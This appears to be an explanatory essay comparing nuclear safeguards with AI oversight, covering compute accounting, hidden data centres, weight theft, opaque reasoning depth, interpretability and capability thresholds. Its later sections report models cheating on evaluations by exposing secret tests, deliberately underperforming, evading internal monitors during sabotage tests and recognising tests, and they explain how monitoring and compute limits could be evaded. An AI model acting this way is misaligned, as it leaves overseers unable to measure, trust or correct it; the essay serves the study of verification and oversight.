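Suppose a declared site has 5,000 H100s and its meters show that all of them ran for 30 days, which is 3.6 million chip-hours. The operator's logs, which pass every check, contain 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about 50% of peak speed. At that rate an H100 does 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the logged work should have taken

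5 × 10^24 / (1.8 × 10^18) = 2.8 million chip-hours

About 0.8 million chip-hours, 23% of the total, are unaccounted for. The log and the number of chip-hours would be the same whether the operator used the missing chip-hours for a secret project of up to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP or was honest and had slow software that reached only 39% of peak speed.

The assumed speed of a chip is like a figure in nuclear accounts that an operator can adjust to make the balance close. Inspectors can check the isotopes in a drum of plutonium, but nobody can go back and measure how efficiently a chip ran last month. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume a high speed, so that operators cannot hide work by claiming their chips ran inefficiently, and then help honest operators reach that speed. They also suggest measuring each chip's power use, since different kinds of work draw power in different patterns.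 That would reduce the uncertainty, but the power readings would still need interpretation. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Software often repeats a calculation because doing it again is quicker than fetching the stored answer. Chips can therefore do many more operations than the model needs, and an inspector has to decide whether to compare the log with the total that includes the repeats or the one that leaves them out. An operator could hide other work by claiming it was repetition, so inspectors would have to limit how much repetition they accepted.

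Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine six fairly independent kinds of evidence, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. They warn that engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices, and that cheats could probably get round the technical kinds until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

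A catalogue by Scher and Thiergart (2025) lists up to a hundred possible measures, including tamper-proof cameras, repeated workloads and automatic sorting of chips' activity by type. Koopmanschap and Barten point to a last resort if more sophisticated methods fail, which is to cut the power and have inspectors confirm that it stays off. A chip without electricity can't compute, so this method doesn't depend on any assumption about chip speed. But the owner would also lose all legitimate uses of the chips.

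### How many chips anyone can find

All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, to estimate how much outsiders can find using public sources.

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total in the world | 20.2 million | 100% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million | 15% |
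| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Not traced to a particular company | 4.5 million | 22% |

The 15% figure makes chips look harder to trace than they are, because Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites. The 4.5 million untraced chips include 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced with more work, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

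A million chips is about 5% of the total, while the IAEA expects an error of 1% at a plant that separates plutonium. This comparison somewhat understates how accurately chips could be counted, because Epoch AI has no right to inspect anything and a treaty would oblige owners to report. But a million chips would fill 200 warehouses like the one in the example, and at H100 speed they could do up to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Inspectors who had traced chips to a company would also still have to find them.

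The hidden warehouse would be hard to spot. A data centre's most obvious feature from above is its cooling equipment. A building of about 2,000 square metres with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants normally found on much bigger buildings. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

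Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. They base this on a single test, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The largest it missed was 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show how the program would do at 6 MW. Inspectors could also ask electricity companies for their records, since chips draw power steadily day and night. However, other businesses do too, including cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 MW, more than ten times what the warehouse needs.

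Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the top of that range would be hard to hide. Baker and colleagues observe that a government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught, so an inspection system is about as good as its weakest part. For AI, the weakest part is probably the search for hidden sites.

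A hidden enrichment plant can be even harder to find. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, so a plant doing the 5,400 units needed for one SQ of HEU in a year would draw about 31 kilowatts, roughly a two-hundredth of what the warehouse needs. On power use, Brundage is right that AI is easier to watch. He expects inspectors to be able to keep track of the ten largest data centres, because each costs billions of dollars, but thinks the top hundred would be much harder.

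### Training spread over small sites

A developer can split the 5,000 chips among several buildings. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small batch of data, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together. In distributed training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data for many steps, and the groups combine their results only occasionally. The groups can then be in different cities and use much slower links.

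Splitting 5,000 chips evenly across ten sites doesn't change the limit on total computation, because their combined peak speed is the same. But each site draws only about 0.6 MW, and its cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's. Fifty sites with 100 chips each would draw little more than 0.1 MW apiece, which would make them hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Companies and smaller research groups keep publishing better ways to train a model across separate small clusters. Barnett considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites, or lower the cluster size at which monitoring starts. One draft agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would start monitoring at 16 H100s, so a developer would have to split 5,000 chips into more than 300 clusters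 to stay below the threshold. A rule that strict would also cover universities and small companies, and inspectors would have far more sites to visit.

Splitting training across many small sites hides it from satellites and electricity records, but not from a count of chips. If all 5,000 chips were registered, they would be missing from somebody's inventory wherever they went. Similarly, stealing a little plutonium from each of many plants still leaves a shortfall at each. A chip registry therefore matters more as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for hidden stocks once, when the agreement began.

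That first search is the hard part, as it was with Iraq's undeclared uranium. Chips have already spread to many countries, some through smugglers who leave no sales records. Barnett says governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban, and might refuse to let rivals into military data centres. He thinks wide dispersal may be effectively irreversible, although most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI development, and his recommendations are for governments that want to keep that option open. Some are modest, such as encouraging small buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead of owning chips.

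Hidden chips fail and go out of date, which helps inspectors, whereas almost all the plutonium-239 that someone hid in 1990 still exists. If 10% of a hidden stock of chips failed each year and no new chips reached the hidden sites, half of it would be gone in under seven years, and the gap in the opening inventory would shrink by itself. However, better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, so the surviving chips could do more each year. Estimates of that improvement range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to Barnett, and even the low end is much faster than the rate at which the chips would fail.

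## Whether anything inside a trained model is conserved

A few chips are enough to run a finished model, so a rule about dangerous models would eventually have to cover the model itself. Its designers would need a quantity to measure, as nuclear safeguards measure kilograms of plutonium.

The amount of plutonium in a store changes only in known ways, an inspector who distrusts the operator can measure it, and more of it means more danger. Researchers have found quantities in AI models, their training and their behaviour that have one or two of these properties, and have called some of them conservation laws.

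### Copies of the weights

A trained model is a file of weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte (TB), which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model doesn't change the file, so in a narrow sense the file is better conserved than plutonium. An inspector could record a fingerprint of the file and confirm a year later that the developer still had the same weights.

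This check wouldn't reveal a theft, because copying leaves the original in place. In the terms of the material balance, the developer starts the year with one model, receives none, ships none and ends with one, so nothing is unaccounted for, even if there are fifty stolen copies. Accounting catches plutonium theft because the stolen material is missing from the store.

Developers can instead limit how fast data leaves the building. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) a second, a copy takes

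8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. If the developer capped outgoing data at 1 gigabyte (GB) a day, the same copy would take 1,000 days.

A company that sells access to its model has to let answers leave its servers, but text takes up little data. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at roughly four bytes each, so a service that sends customers 10 billion tokens a day needs about 40 GB of outgoing data. If its cap on outgoing data leaves 10% to spare, a thief who uses only the spare capacity can take 4 GB a day and needs 250 days to copy 1 TB of weights. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one, which often reduces a model's ability only slightly, would cut that to 125 days.

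A cap like this protects the weights from outside thieves and dishonest employees. It doesn't constrain the developer, who controls the cables and can raise the cap or carry the weights out on a drive.

Developers can also encrypt the file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, lists checkpoint encryption among the steps that secured Astra's development. An encrypted checkpoint is useless to a thief without the key. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, so even a cap of 1 GB a day would let it through in a few thousandths of a second. The developer has to protect the key in some other way, such as by keeping it inside the chips that run the model.

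A stolen file is also harder to recover than nuclear material, because nobody can show that a thief who returns it has kept no copy. If a country returns 8 kg of missing plutonium, inspectors can weigh it and close the account.

The size of the file also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A terabyte of random numbers is harmless, but takes as long to steal as a terabyte of a leading model's weights.

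### Conservation laws in training

Training conserves something, at least in an idealised form. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

The smallest useful example has two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input x by both of them:

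f(x) = u·v·x

The loss L depends only on the product uv. Write L′ for the rate at which the loss changes as uv changes. If training moves the weights continuously, in infinitely small steps, then

du/dt = −v·L′ and dv/dt = −u·L′

The rate of change of u² − v² is therefore

2u·(−v·L′) − 2v·(−u·L′) = 0

The two terms cancel whatever the training data are, so u² − v² never changes.

Real training takes finite steps. With a step of size η, the new weights are u − ηvL′ and v − ηuL′. Squaring and subtracting them gives

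(u² − v²) × (1 − η²L′²)

Suppose u is 2 and v is 1, so the model doubles its input, but the multiplier that fits the training data is 6. If the loss is ½(uv − 6)², then L′ is −4. A step of size 0.05 moves u to 2.2 and v to 1.4, and u² − v² falls from 3 to 2.88, a drop of 4%. If the step size is a tenth as large, each step reduces u² − v² by about a hundredth as much, but training needs about ten times as many steps, so the total drift falls to about a tenth.

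Larger networks have more of these laws. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) proposed a procedure for counting a given network's laws, and noted that finite steps disrupt exact conservation. Their *Keep the Momentum* (2024) gives the laws for some common designs. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, each hidden unit has its own conserved number, which is the sum of the squares of its incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights.

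These laws could still be useful to an inspector even though real training breaks them. Plutonium-241 decays, but nuclear accounting can correct for the loss because physicists can predict its rate. Similarly, *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) works out how the quantities in these laws change under more realistic training conditions, including finite steps and random batches of data. It describes how 12,751 separate combinations of weights changed during training in VGG-16, an image-recognition network.

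The bigger problem is that these quantities are almost unrelated to what the model does. In the two-weight example, continuous training ends with u at about 2.77 and v at about 2.16, so the model multiplies its input by 6 instead of 2, but u² − v² is still 3. Someone could also change the weights from 2 and 1 to 4 and ½ without any training. The model would still double its input, but u² − v² would rise from 3 to 15.75.

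An inspector with access to the weights could measure the quantity exactly and learn a little about how training began. But a developer could set it to almost any value without affecting the model's abilities, and those abilities could grow greatly while the quantity stayed the same.

### Schaffer's law of generalisation

*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. This sounds much closer to what an inspector wants. If it applied to a single model, a large gain in one ability would require a loss somewhere else.

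Suppose a program has to learn a rule that answers yes or no to each of eight possible inputs. It is given the right answers for four of them and must predict the other four. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to fill in those four answers, and each belongs to a different rule that fits the answers it was given. Whatever the program predicts, its score depends on which rule is the true one. The law adds up its scores across all 16 rules.

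| Correct predictions out of 4 | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is two out of four, which is what guessing would get. Every program has this average, since the table doesn't depend on how the program makes its predictions. Schaffer's law measures performance as the gain or loss compared with guessing, and these gains and losses add up to zero over all the rules.

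The sum includes every possible rule, and most of them have no pattern. Chemistry, software and human language have many regular patterns, so a program biased toward patterns does well on them. The same bias makes it do badly on rules with no pattern, which nobody needs it to learn. A reply published the next year, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted that the law was true but argued that its sum is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. It proposed weighting each rule by how likely it is to occur.

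Schaffer's law therefore puts no limit on any one model. A model could get better at both finding software flaws and designing toxins in the same month, and the law would still hold because the offsetting losses would be on random puzzles.

AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes an exact law for kernel regression, a method that makes predictions from the training examples most similar to a new case. The method breaks any target into basic patterns, each with a "learnability" close to 1 if the method recovers the pattern and close to 0 if it misses it. The learnabilities of all the patterns add up to the number of training examples, so a method that learns 60 patterns almost perfectly from 100 examples has only about 40 units of learnability left for all the others.

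This total is fixed, and someone who knew the size of the training set would know it. But it doesn't show how the total is divided among the patterns the method learned, and any danger would depend on which patterns those were. The result is also for kernel regression, which describes some very wide neural networks reasonably well but is a poor guide to training a large language model.

### How much reasoning can stay unwritten

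The closest thing to a physical bound on what a model can do in secret comes from how language models produce text. Most are transformers, which pass the text so far through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token, then repeat the process with that token added. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble.

In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through the written token. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous result therefore has to appear partly in writing. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

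Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in a model's computation where each operation has to wait for the one before, and where the chain doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. Each operation is simple and combines at most two numbers. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but only ten steps in a row, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the sums can be added in pairs, and so on.

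The exact definition of depth uses the shallowest arrangement of operations, within a size limit, that gives the same outputs as the model. Nobody can search through all the arrangements, so in practice researchers calculate the depth of one and use it as an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which anyone can download, the bound rises from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The bound is thus only 2.6 times as large for 27 times as many weights. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

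Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, a d of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is

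60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920

Changes to the design can raise this number enormously, as the same 60-layer model shows.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, which writes a token after every pass | 4,920 |
| Looped transformer, which goes through its layers four times before writing | About 19,700 |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds its internal state back for 1,000 passes without writing | About 4.9 million |
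| Any design with an unreadable memory that it can reread and rewrite | No fixed limit |

The first three rows are ceilings, like the reactor rule of about a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, but a developer can raise the ceiling on depth by redesigning the model. Depth also isn't a stock that gets used up, so a model that does a lot of hidden reasoning today can do just as much tomorrow.

### What the depth figure leaves out

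A model's measured depth depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts and signals don't count as readable, but only 1.1 times if they do. By comparison, the dispute over whether 4 kg or 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a weapon involves a factor of two.

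Sheffield and colleagues use a rule about training to try to settle whether written tokens are readable. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material people can understand, the developer hasn't added a new set of symbols, and nobody has modified the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Anyone with the design, the training recipe and the plan for using the model can apply the rule before training starts, which would suit an inspector well. A company could also report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, which would reveal little about a secret design.

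Under this definition, a model's written reasoning still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback because they want a measure that doesn't depend on how training turns out. They also admit that their definition gives too high a figure for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because of long chains of operations that take very little compute.

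They found no open model with written reasoning above a depth of 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The only official figure they cite for closed models comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't check the comparison or turn it into a number.

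It's also unclear how many steps a harmful plan takes. A depth of 5,000 may be plenty for deciding to give a wrong answer but far too little for planning a complicated fraud. The measure counts only steps in a row, so a model can do a lot of work in parallel without increasing it. A model might also hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who deliberately trained a model to do this would eventually succeed.

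### Astra's reasoning

Astra's case suggests that developers can lose sight of a model's reasoning without a dramatic change in depth. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI called the decline "substantial" in the accompanying model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

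OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It had also seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the theory of serial depth quite well, since tasks that need few steps are the ones a model can do without writing anything down.

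The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered claims that Astra is a looped transformer, and quoted safety experts who worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, and that this could have contributed significantly to the decline. If they are right, a change that looks small compared with latent reasoning has already made a noticeable difference; otherwise, something the measure leaves out caused the decline.

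### Tests that the model can affect

Most of what anyone knows about a model's abilities comes from scoring its work on tasks. A model can react to being tested in ways that change its score, whereas plutonium doesn't react to being weighed.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

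| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The test itself was part of the problem. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change a high estimate substantially.

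METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. An inspector in this position has a reasonable opinion about the model but no measurement that a sceptical government would have to accept.

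Better tasks could make cheating harder, but a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test is a more awkward problem, as the evidence would look like good behaviour. METR noticed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to translate a model's internal activity into English. The method showed that Claude registered being in an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations. These figures show only that Claude has the opportunity to behave differently in tests, not that it does.

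Suppose a model does something harmful in 4% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 26% of test problems, testers will see harm in about 3% of all test problems, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 95%, they will see harm in 0.2%, and the model will look twenty times safer than it is. Running more tests wouldn't help, but measuring more cans of plutonium always does, because an emptied can stays empty during an inspection.

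Nuclear inspectors only have to worry about the operator cheating, while an AI tester may have to worry about both the developer and the model. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

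### Measuring the model from inside

An inspector might avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internal activity instead of its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, makes the best case for this. At each layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers measured how small changes in one layer's activations alter the final layer, which determines the model's next word, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a fixed table of numbers for each layer. Multiplying a set of activations by the table produces a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output, now or later.

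These words often described reasoning that never appeared in the output. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When asked to think of a sport, the model answered "Soccer", but after the researchers swapped the internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

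Two of their results look almost like the measurements an inspector needs. Typically only about 25 of these word directions were active at once, which suggests a limited capacity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model did about as well as before at simple tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, but its score on questions that required two steps of silent reasoning fell to nearly zero. The removal hurt arithmetic much less when the model could write out its working. At least for those tasks, hidden reasoning seems to go through a small channel that people can read.

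The method may also help with test awareness. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared inside a model during safety evaluations, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that was otherwise hidden. An inspector could treat such words as a warning that a good result might not carry over to real use.

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic’s request, accepted that the method had clearly found something significant, but warned that readers can easily overinterpret an analysis done after the results are known.

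As a safeguards instrument, the method has gaps that a plutonium detector doesn't. An inspector needs the model's weights to use it, and developers guard these closely. It can detect only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. The word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and some readings made no sense to the researchers. The figure of 25 is a median that varies with the text, and no known limit prevents another model from having a larger capacity.

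Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these words would be enough to catch a dangerous model. They found that well-practised tasks bypass the channel, and a harmful habit might do the same if training had reinforced it often enough. A model could therefore be dangerous even if monitoring found no alarming words, and finding many would not measure how much harm the model could do.

Training can also change the readings. The researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write reflections on ethics when someone interrupted its work. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test where an earlier step had faked a software bug, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active inside the model, and when the researchers removed them, the score went back up to 0.22. This is an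 encouraging way to improve a model, but a developer might be able to train a model just to give a clean reading. An inspector couldn't tell from the reading alone whether the training had removed a harmful plan or only the words for it.

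## How much AI capability counts as dangerous

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to set thresholds for dangerous AI, although nobody can yet tell how dangerous a model is from its weights or test scores. Some thresholds limit the computation that goes into a model. Others are based on abilities that call for extra safeguards, or on the number of deaths that would count as a catastrophe. The 8 kg figure for plutonium sets a fairly high standard for these thresholds because it rests partly on physics, an inspector can weigh the material, and the number means about the same today as it did in 1977.

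### Limits on training compute

Of the AI thresholds, training compute looks most like a significant quantity (SQ), because it measures an ingredient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the lowest compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The highest threshold, 10^26 FLOP, appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and in New York's RAISE Act, whose amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

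| Text | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^23 | Ban on further training of models that already exist |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban on any training run |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious incidents |

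Neither state changed its figure in 2026. New York's governor signed the amended act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* still gave the law's limit as 10^26 in September.

None of these limits comes from a calculation of how much computation a dangerous model takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating abilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it. Developers know roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, so governments use computation as a stand-in. Scher and colleagues give the same reason and call their numbers guesses.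 They put the ban at 10^24 because they don't expect models trained with less to be dangerous with current methods, and because this leaves some room for methods to improve. That limit is slightly below the computation used to train strong models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24.

California's lawmakers also wanted to spare small companies. The findings at the start of SB 53 call for legislation that follows the most advanced models without burdening developers of less advanced ones. The 10^26 threshold therefore mostly picks out a few very large companies. Nobody has shown that a model just above it is more dangerous than one just below it.

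The IAEA ranks nuclear materials by their potential use in weapons, according to *Case Study*, von Knebel's review of safeguards that looks for lessons for AI. Radioactivity would have been easy to measure but a poor guide to that potential. Training compute is a similar stand-in for AI capability. It is a better guide than radioactivity, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but it measures what goes into training a model rather than what the model can do.

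Developers can count their own FLOP, and inspectors with enough access could check the count against the chips' peak speed. Outsiders have a much harder time estimating the total. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* wrongly put the 10^26 limit "several orders of magnitude" above existing models. Belfield gives 2×10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is a fifth of the limit, and Epoch AI's estimates put some later models above it.

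The unit is also less precisely defined than a kilogram. Both state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how many bits each number has. Chips do more operations a second on numbers with fewer bits, so the total depends partly on an engineering choice that has little to do with how capable the model is. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

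### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Engineers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation, through better data, designs and training methods. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

10^26 / r^t

after t years. The hidden warehouse of 5,000 H100s from the earlier example would need 231 days at peak speed for the full 10^26.

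| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After two years | Time for the warehouse to do the two-year amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 26 days |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 6 days |
| 60 times | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 1.5 hours |

Barnett reported estimates of the yearly improvement ranging from 3 to 60 times. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 give a rough check on the low end. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used almost seven times less computation, which works out to about 3 times a year. It was also the better model, so the true rate for this pair was higher. A steady rate of 60 times a year looks implausible, because developers could then have matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024 with about 1.5×10^22 FLOP, and no known model has come close to doing so with that little computation.

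Even the slowest rate would make a nuclear threshold useless. If the plutonium needed for a weapon had started at 8 kg in 1977 and fallen by a factor of three every year, a country would have needed about 0.14 g by 1987. A better design can save some material, but physics sets a minimum, and no design can make a few grams explode. Nobody has found a similar minimum for training compute, if one exists.

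The drift also creates a conflict between two purposes of a compute limit: covering only a small number of systems and tracking a fixed level of ability. According to Belfield, governments intend the 10^26 figure to rise over time so that it serves the first purpose. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation behind leading models was growing four to five times a year. A limit that kept pace with them would reach at least 1.6×10^27 in two years, while one that tracked a fixed level of ability would fall to 1.1×10^25 or lower, a difference of more than 140 times. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

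Scher and colleagues want to stop the drift itself by restricting research into better training methods. Under their treaty, anyone training above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Nuclear safeguards have not needed a ban on progress in physics to keep the 8 kg figure meaningful. Research would also be harder to inspect than chips, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with very little equipment. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers for much of the checking.

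Their limits also leave a gap for small clusters. The treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips would take around a week to do 10^22 FLOP, which is correct if the chips run at peak speed. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take two years, too slow for most cheats, but 10^23, the limit on further training of existing models, would take only about 72 days. Even at half speed, someone with a legal cluster could break that limit in five months.

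### Computation after training

A developer can also make a model more capable without adding to its training total, by letting it use more computation when it runs. Both state laws count later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on a particular task, towards the 10^26, but they don't count the computation used in running the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task in 5% of its attempts, and the user can tell which attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, 59 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success, which takes 59 times as much computation as a single attempt.

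Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, is another way around the limit. A company that distilled someone else's model could gain much of its ability while staying far below 10^26 operations. The original RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate covered distilled models if the computation for them cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition has no such clause.

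The original text of New York's act applied to a large model only if its computation also cost more than $100 million. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same condition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours at half of peak speed, so New York's act would have stopped covering such a run once an H100-hour cost less than about $1.80. New York's lawmakers removed the condition in the amended act, so cheaper computing can no longer shrink the law's coverage in this way.

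### Capability levels and "cannot rule out"

AI companies try to deal with abilities directly in their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels called High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

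A definition based on what a model can do goes out of date more slowly than a compute limit. If a model can break into a well-defended power grid, it doesn't matter whether its developer used 10^26 FLOP or 10^24 to train it. But an inspector has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help, and the evidence comes from tests that a model may recognise or cheat on.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Reuters reported at the time. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI described Astra as its first model at that level. It had used similar reasoning about seven months earlier, in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

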